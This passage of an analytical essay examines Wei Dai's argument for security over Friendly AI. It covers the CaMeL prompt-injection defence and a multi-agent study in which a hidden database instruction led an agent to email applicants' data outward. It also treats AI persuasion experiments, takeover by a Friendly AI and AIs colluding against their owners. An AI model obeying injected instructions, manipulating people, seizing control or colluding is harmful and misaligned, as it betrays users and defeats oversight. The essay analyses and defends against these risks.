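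Even here, commenters disagreed about definitions. One asked whether an electronic key that senses the lock and adjusts its own shape would count as a pick. In reply, Omohundro proposed designing the lock so that no information about the right key reaches the part an attacker can touch. This is a good specification, and it doesn't mention goals, but it cannot protect against someone who persuades the owner to hand over the key.

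The largest public programme of this kind has since moved towards such narrow problems. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work and turned to a broader set of verification tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating these tools was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes cybersecurity as the programme's focus. Dalrymple attributed the change to the rapid progress of general AI models and the need for quicker results. He did not cite the difficulty of specifying human values, though a firewall avoids it.

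### Prompt injection and the robot servant

Today's AI agents are a close real-world counterpart to Dai's robot servant. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it while working for its user follows them. The agent may send the user's private files to a stranger and then report that it has finished its task.

A defence called CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. The second model reads the outside text but has no access to tools. Other software tracks where each piece of data came from and can refuse to send it to the wrong place. Hostile text may affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add new ones.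 Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity and define it without referring to goals.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested what happens when several such agents work together. They asked a system of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' information. In the applicant database, they had hidden an instruction to email the information to an outside address. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and the first two stuck to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the information to the outside address.

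The researchers then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new channels. The agents completed somewhat fewer of their legitimate tasks, though the strongest models lost little. The 0.2% rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who knows about the weakness between agents can target it every time.

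These results are the best evidence against step 2 of Dai's argument. Engineers can prevent one important kind of subversion by controlling how instructions reach a machine, without describing what the machine or its owner wants. The protection has limits that Dai would recognise. A job applicant can still put a lie in the database, and the agent will pass it on to Julie. Someone also has to decide which data may go where, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies. Above all, CaMeL assumes that the planning model serves the user. If training has given that model other aims, it can write a plan that serves those aims instead, and the software will carry it out.

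### Persuasion and the fortress owner

The corresponding evidence for people comes from experiments on persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their agreement with a position on public policy, finance or health, and most then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations and not to deceive in others. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to one-sided information.

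The model changed what people believed and what they then did, in tasks that included committing money. The results varied between subjects and countries. Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make the model more successful.

Changing someone's mind doesn't have to subvert them. A saver who learns about a fund's high fees and moves the money still wants a comfortable retirement, and is now more likely to have one. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the process each uses. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that the listener can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. Like control-flow integrity, this test concerns how an influence gets in, and it doesn't require a list of the person's goals.

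The test can miss an attack like the one on Dai's fortress owner. The AI sends him an argument, he examines it as carefully as he can, and it persuades him. If the AI used no trick that anyone can identify, the argument is an attack only because it is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which the most persuasive AI messages were those richest in factual claims, so a dangerous message may look much like a helpful one. Nobody has shown that an AI can replace a person's deepest goals in this way. The experiments measured only changes of opinion on particular questions after short conversations.

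### The security mindset

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from security, which was that researchers should work on the goals of AI systems with the habits of a good security engineer. He called these habits the security mindset, a phrase the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had popularised. In a dialogue published in 2017, he contrasted it with "ordinary paranoia", which means thinking of possible attacks and blocking each one. For example, a website owner who fears that the password file will be stolen might hide it more carefully. A better engineer would store only values computed from the passwords with a one-way function, so that the system depends less on keeping the file secret.

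For AI, this means looking for designs whose safety rests on few assumptions, instead of correcting each kind of bad behaviour as it appears. This matters because a capable AI searches through many possible plans and can find a gap in its instructions even if it has no wish to defeat its designers.

A contributor to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong discussion, accepted that people need security against a powerful adversary but thought they should avoid building one. Designers should instead make an AI that tries to do what they want, the contributor argued, and treat securing a hostile one as the last resort. Like Dai, this contributor puts goals before security, but the approach does not protect people from an AI that somebody else has built, which is what Dai's fortress owner faces.

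Dai still worries about this. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025) lists problems he had spent years trying to make clear to others, including the likely advantage of attack over defence and the weaknesses of "provable" safety. It also includes AI manipulation of people, which he describes as adversarial attacks on humans and says can be unintentional. This goes further than the 2012 post, where an Unfriendly AI attacks on purpose. An AI that only wants to please its users could gradually change what they value without anyone planning it.

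Protection would require a way to tell when a persuasive argument about values is wrong. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that this may depend on solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people can do it well. He thinks that could take several decades, and doubts there will be enough time without a long pause in AI development. He sees some hope in future AI advisers who could explain such problems to the people in charge, but the advisers would have to be good at philosophy.

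## Enforcement by a Friendly AI, by law or by many parties

In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai describes Friendly AI as an "offensive approach to the problem of security", by which he means taking over the world. The idea follows from his first argument. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, people who each guard their own property will eventually lose it. They would be safer if a single power they could trust stopped attacks before they began.

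Policing already works partly this way, since few front doors would keep out a determined burglar and people rely on the police to make burglary rare. A Friendly AI would do the same job against opponents no police force could catch, so it would have to be stronger than every other agent and remain so. An attacker who faces a million separate owners can pick the weakest, but a dominant AI would have only itself to protect and could use most of the world's resources to do it. If it failed, though, everyone would lose their protection at once.

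### Epiphany's objections

The commenter Epiphany objected that such an AI would itself be a security risk. If attackers can break into every other kind of system, they can presumably break into this one and give it new orders.

Dai replied that a Friendly AI could find and repair low-level flaws, such as bugs in its processor design or networking software, and could get physical security by controlling the world around it. But high-level flaws would remain, such as a weakness in the AI's reasoning that let someone argue it into serving a new master. Dai said such flaws were hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness. An AI that an opponent can persuade in this way is in the same position as his fortress owner, except that it controls everyone's property.

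As an example of physical security, Dai suggested that the AI could "virtualize" everyone else by replacing them with software copies. Epiphany answered that the originals would be dead. Dai said he had assumed the procedure was harmless but was not sure, and that the AI could instead keep people in their bodies and put them in simulated surroundings. Epiphany thought this would take away their independence and dignity.

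Another commenter thought it was a mistake to judge the AI by whether its decisions sounded acceptable. If its designers had succeeded, it would judge such matters more reliably than any person could. People would have to know from its design that it was Friendly, because they could not usefully analyse its behaviour. This argument is consistent, but it leaves no second check. If an AI moved everyone into simulations, people could not tell from its behaviour whether it had good reasons or was faulty.

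Epiphany also worried that the AI's builders, with reason to fear hackers and kidnappers, might give themselves a secret way to control it in an emergency. After using it once, they would find other occasions that seemed to justify using it again. People would resent and resist the resulting restrictions, and the builders would respond by adding more. Epiphany cited the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. The experiment is poor evidence because the experimenters had encouraged the guards to be harsh, but the temptation Epiphany describes is plausible without it.

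Epiphany proposed giving everyone access to AI instead, arguing that nobody can take over a room in which everyone else has a gun. The comparison works only if the others can respond in time, and if attacking is easy, whoever attacks first may win before they can.

### Dai's indirect route

Dai wanted the builders of a Friendly AI to raise their own intelligence above the human level first, because they might then notice high-level flaws that ordinary people would miss. Elsewhere in the thread, he says he does not want people to try to build general AI directly, "Friendly or otherwise", so his remark about taking over the world was not a recommendation.

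Epiphany objected that other people could raise their intelligence too, and that some of them would attack the AI. But Dai's builders need only enough understanding to build the AI correctly and enough time to finish it. After that, the AI can defend itself, so the builders don't have to stay ahead of everyone forever.

Dai mentioned a difficulty with the indirect route. One way to create smarter minds might be uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. But research on uploading would also show engineers how brains work, and someone might use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI before the first upload was ready.

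AI has since advanced ahead of human intelligence enhancement, contrary to the order Dai wanted. Companies now sell AI systems with very broad abilities, while nobody knows how to raise a healthy adult's intelligence far above the human range.

### Law as the enforcer

Szabo proposed an existing enforcer, the law. He said it was the offensive approach to security, unless Dai meant something more like the military. A court can order the police to seize a thief's assets, no matter how bad the victim's locks were.

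Szabo thought no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, because millions of people had developed law over more than a thousand years and tested it every day on real agents with different values. Dai asked what "compete" meant. It could mean that a society run by a Friendly AI would lose a war against one ruled by law, fall behind it economically or serve its people less well. These are very different predictions, and Szabo did not say which he had in mind.

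A lawyer in the thread disagreed with him, arguing that law sets out when to use force, but individual police officers apply it, and many of them care little about the abstract questions that matter for AI. The lawyer also called legislators "backdoors", because the US Congress can override almost any rule made by judges by passing a statute. An AI could therefore try to escape a law by influencing the people who write it.

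Another commenter pointed out that courts depend on loyal security forces and on citizens who broadly agree about right and wrong. Even among humans, the finance industry often finds ways around new regulations. It is also easier to restrain the weak than the strong, so ordinary law enforcement may be a poor guide to controlling superhuman AI. The commenter thought civilian control of the military was a better comparison, since soldiers could overthrow the officials who command them. Coups have become rarer in developed countries, but the commenter credited changes in ideology and technology more than law.

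In the military comparison, enforcement still depends on goals, because soldiers obey an elected government partly out of a belief that they should. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and police, the law will hold only as long as those systems are loyal to it. The commenter did concede to Szabo that if laws turned out to be easy to enforce on AI systems, people could probably manage even superhuman ones with very alien goals.

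### Hayek and evolved institutions

Szabo recommended the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* to readers who wanted to understand his view. Hayek argued that institutions such as property and markets grew by trial and error and hold more knowledge than any planner could collect. In Hayek's account, a rule can work even if nobody knows why, because groups that followed it prospered and others copied them.

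One commenter used this idea to make the best defence of Szabo in the thread. The commenter argued that whole societies have tried out rules on one another throughout history, which amounts to an enormous search. A few philosophers cannot repeat that search by thinking, and neither can a new AI that knows no more than they do. People who believed they could design a better society have often been wrong, with terrible consequences, so Szabo could reasonably distrust the next such proposal even if he found the argument for it persuasive.

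This policy would also protect the owner of Dai's fortress, who lost everything by accepting a convincing argument. But anyone who follows it will reject sound proposals as well as bad ones.

The commenter replied to this defence by suggesting that people who cannot repeat history's search may still be able to build something that can. The commenter also suggested that at least some designers of Friendly AI hoped to describe the process by which people arrive at their values and have the AI continue it, rather than work out all the right values themselves.

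Another weakness in Szabo's argument is that legal rules have been tested only on people, who need one another's cooperation, cannot copy themselves and are rarely much smarter than the judge. The rules may fail on software that can copy itself to another country in seconds. Trial and error also works only if someone survives the errors. Hayek gives a strong reason not to replace existing institutions with one untested design, but a much weaker reason to expect that those institutions can control a superintelligence.

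### A decentralised order

Peterson and colleagues combine Szabo's two subjects, security and institutions. They regard civilisation as an existing superintelligence made up of people, organisations and machines that make requests of one another. People usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain from it, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, towards changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and colleagues think civilisation is safer because it has no overall goal, so nobody has to decide what that goal should be.

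They want advanced AI to become part of this order. Many parties would release AI systems at the same time, for many different ends, and no system would be strong enough to dominate. Secure software would hold each one to agreed rules. Their model is the US Constitution, which set the parts of government against one another because its framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than achieving an ideal state.

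They answer Dai's first argument by saying that a formal proof of security holds however intelligent the attacker is, so people could build secure systems before superhuman AI arrives. They reply to the second that people can live together safely without agreeing on an account of human goals. They compare a Friendly AI to a benevolent dictator. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they say that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

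They say less about the fortress owner. They discuss an AI that persuades its keepers to release it, and find such gullibility implausible but cannot rule it out. Later experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions and some of their actions, so this confidence looks premature.

Peterson and colleagues also recognize that property rights are of little use to people who own nothing. If human skills lose their economic value, people will need capital to take part in exchange. They propose an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, with most of each share held in trust at first. This would extend Szabo's trust fund to people who would otherwise own too little, but like his version, it depends on property rights continuing to be respected.

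Even rules written in software can have a back door of the kind the lawyer described. In 2016, hackers exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, and took about $60 million. Enough of the network's participants then agreed to change the code, creating a new version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because Ethereum's founding principle was that "code is law".

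The plan depends on no AI getting far ahead of the others. Peterson and colleagues think a gradual rise of AI would be safer, but they agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sudden one is more likely. They argue that anyone able to choose the goals of the first superintelligence could instead spread the technology among many parties. The winner of the race would then have to give up its advantage, and nobody would be protected if the winner could not control the AI. They describe a similar problem with nanotechnology weapons, to which they see no simple answer: each side may strike first for fear that the other will, even if neither wants a war.

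### Defensive acceleration

Dai took the poor economics of defence as given. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, says he thinks people can improve them by choosing which technologies to develop. He calls this "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. The essay covers defence against large physical threats, disease, hacking and misleading information. Disinfecting indoor air, for example, would protect people from a pandemic and be of almost no use to an attacker.

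Buterin also ran polls on what to do with a technology too dangerous for general use. An overwhelming majority preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, on all three platforms and for each of three possible monopolists. Most respondents were presumably his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion.

Buterin's approach is a good reply to Dai's first argument, at least where a defensive technology is available. It helps less with the second, because people can usually agree on who the attacker was in a hack but may disagree about whether a persuasive philosophical argument was an attack.

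By January 2025, Buterin thought defensive technology might not be enough. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as writing that "we can't just accelerate the good". Coinlive, another such site, reports that he added two measures to his plan: legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Both would need enforcement, so d/acc now relies partly on law.

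### Plan C

Buterin's newest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), attacks a plan that resembles Dai's offensive approach. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against the view that employees who think their AI company endangers the world should resign and speak out. Alexander wanted to keep open an option called Plan C. As Buterin describes it, companies that take alignment seriously would first race ahead of the others. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would jointly pause and concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible, then release it just before their rivals caught up.

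Buterin criticises the plan using a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays. An asymmetric weapon, such as evidence in a fair debate, is stronger in the hands of people who are right, while a symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for everyone. A lead in AI is symmetric because it helps whoever holds it, and every competitor may sincerely believe it deserves to win. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his warning that several laboratories following such a plan could see one another as threats and start an arms race.

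Alexander replied that he would much prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments. In the passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he names a pause among the more careful companies as his second choice and accepts that they might fail to arrange one. He and Buterin disagree mainly about what to do if there is no general pause. Dai's 2012 condition would rule out Plan C, because its builders would be people of ordinary intelligence working in a hurry.

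EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists Buterin's alternatives as public access to models, defences spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. It also includes a proposal to split model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, presumably so that no party can run the model alone. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam also sees concentrated power as the greatest risk. He argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly and that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to frontier AI.

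The recent discoveries in cryptography count against opening every model at once, because the companies' lead let them warn the public about the weaknesses before most attackers had equally good tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks some future discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. But the lead also left a few companies to decide what everyone else should know.

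### The balance of power among AIs

Both decentralised plans work only if the weaker parties can keep up with the leader well enough to resist it, which depends on how AI capability grows. Exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant, faster-than-exponential growth increases it, and a sudden jump could let the leader take over.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Suppose instead that AI speeds up its own development, so that capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date in months and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 1 + 3/(T − t), which is 1.25 a year before T, 4 a month before and about 14 a week before. Real growth would have to slow down before T, but by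 then the leader might already have won.

The outcome also depends on d, the number of units of attack that one unit of defence can stop. A follower who puts everything into defence can hold out as long as d is greater than the leader's advantage. With steady doubling, a d of 1.5 is always enough. With accelerating growth, even a d of 10 fails about ten days before T, unless several followers combine their efforts. Buterin's defensive technologies would raise d, and wider access to models would reduce the leader's advantage. Dai's first argument implies that d is below 1 in most fields, in which case an attacker only as strong as the defender could win.

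This calculation assumes that every AI serves its owner. If the followers' AIs shared the leader's goals, or made a deal with it at their owners' expense, having many AIs would not protect people.
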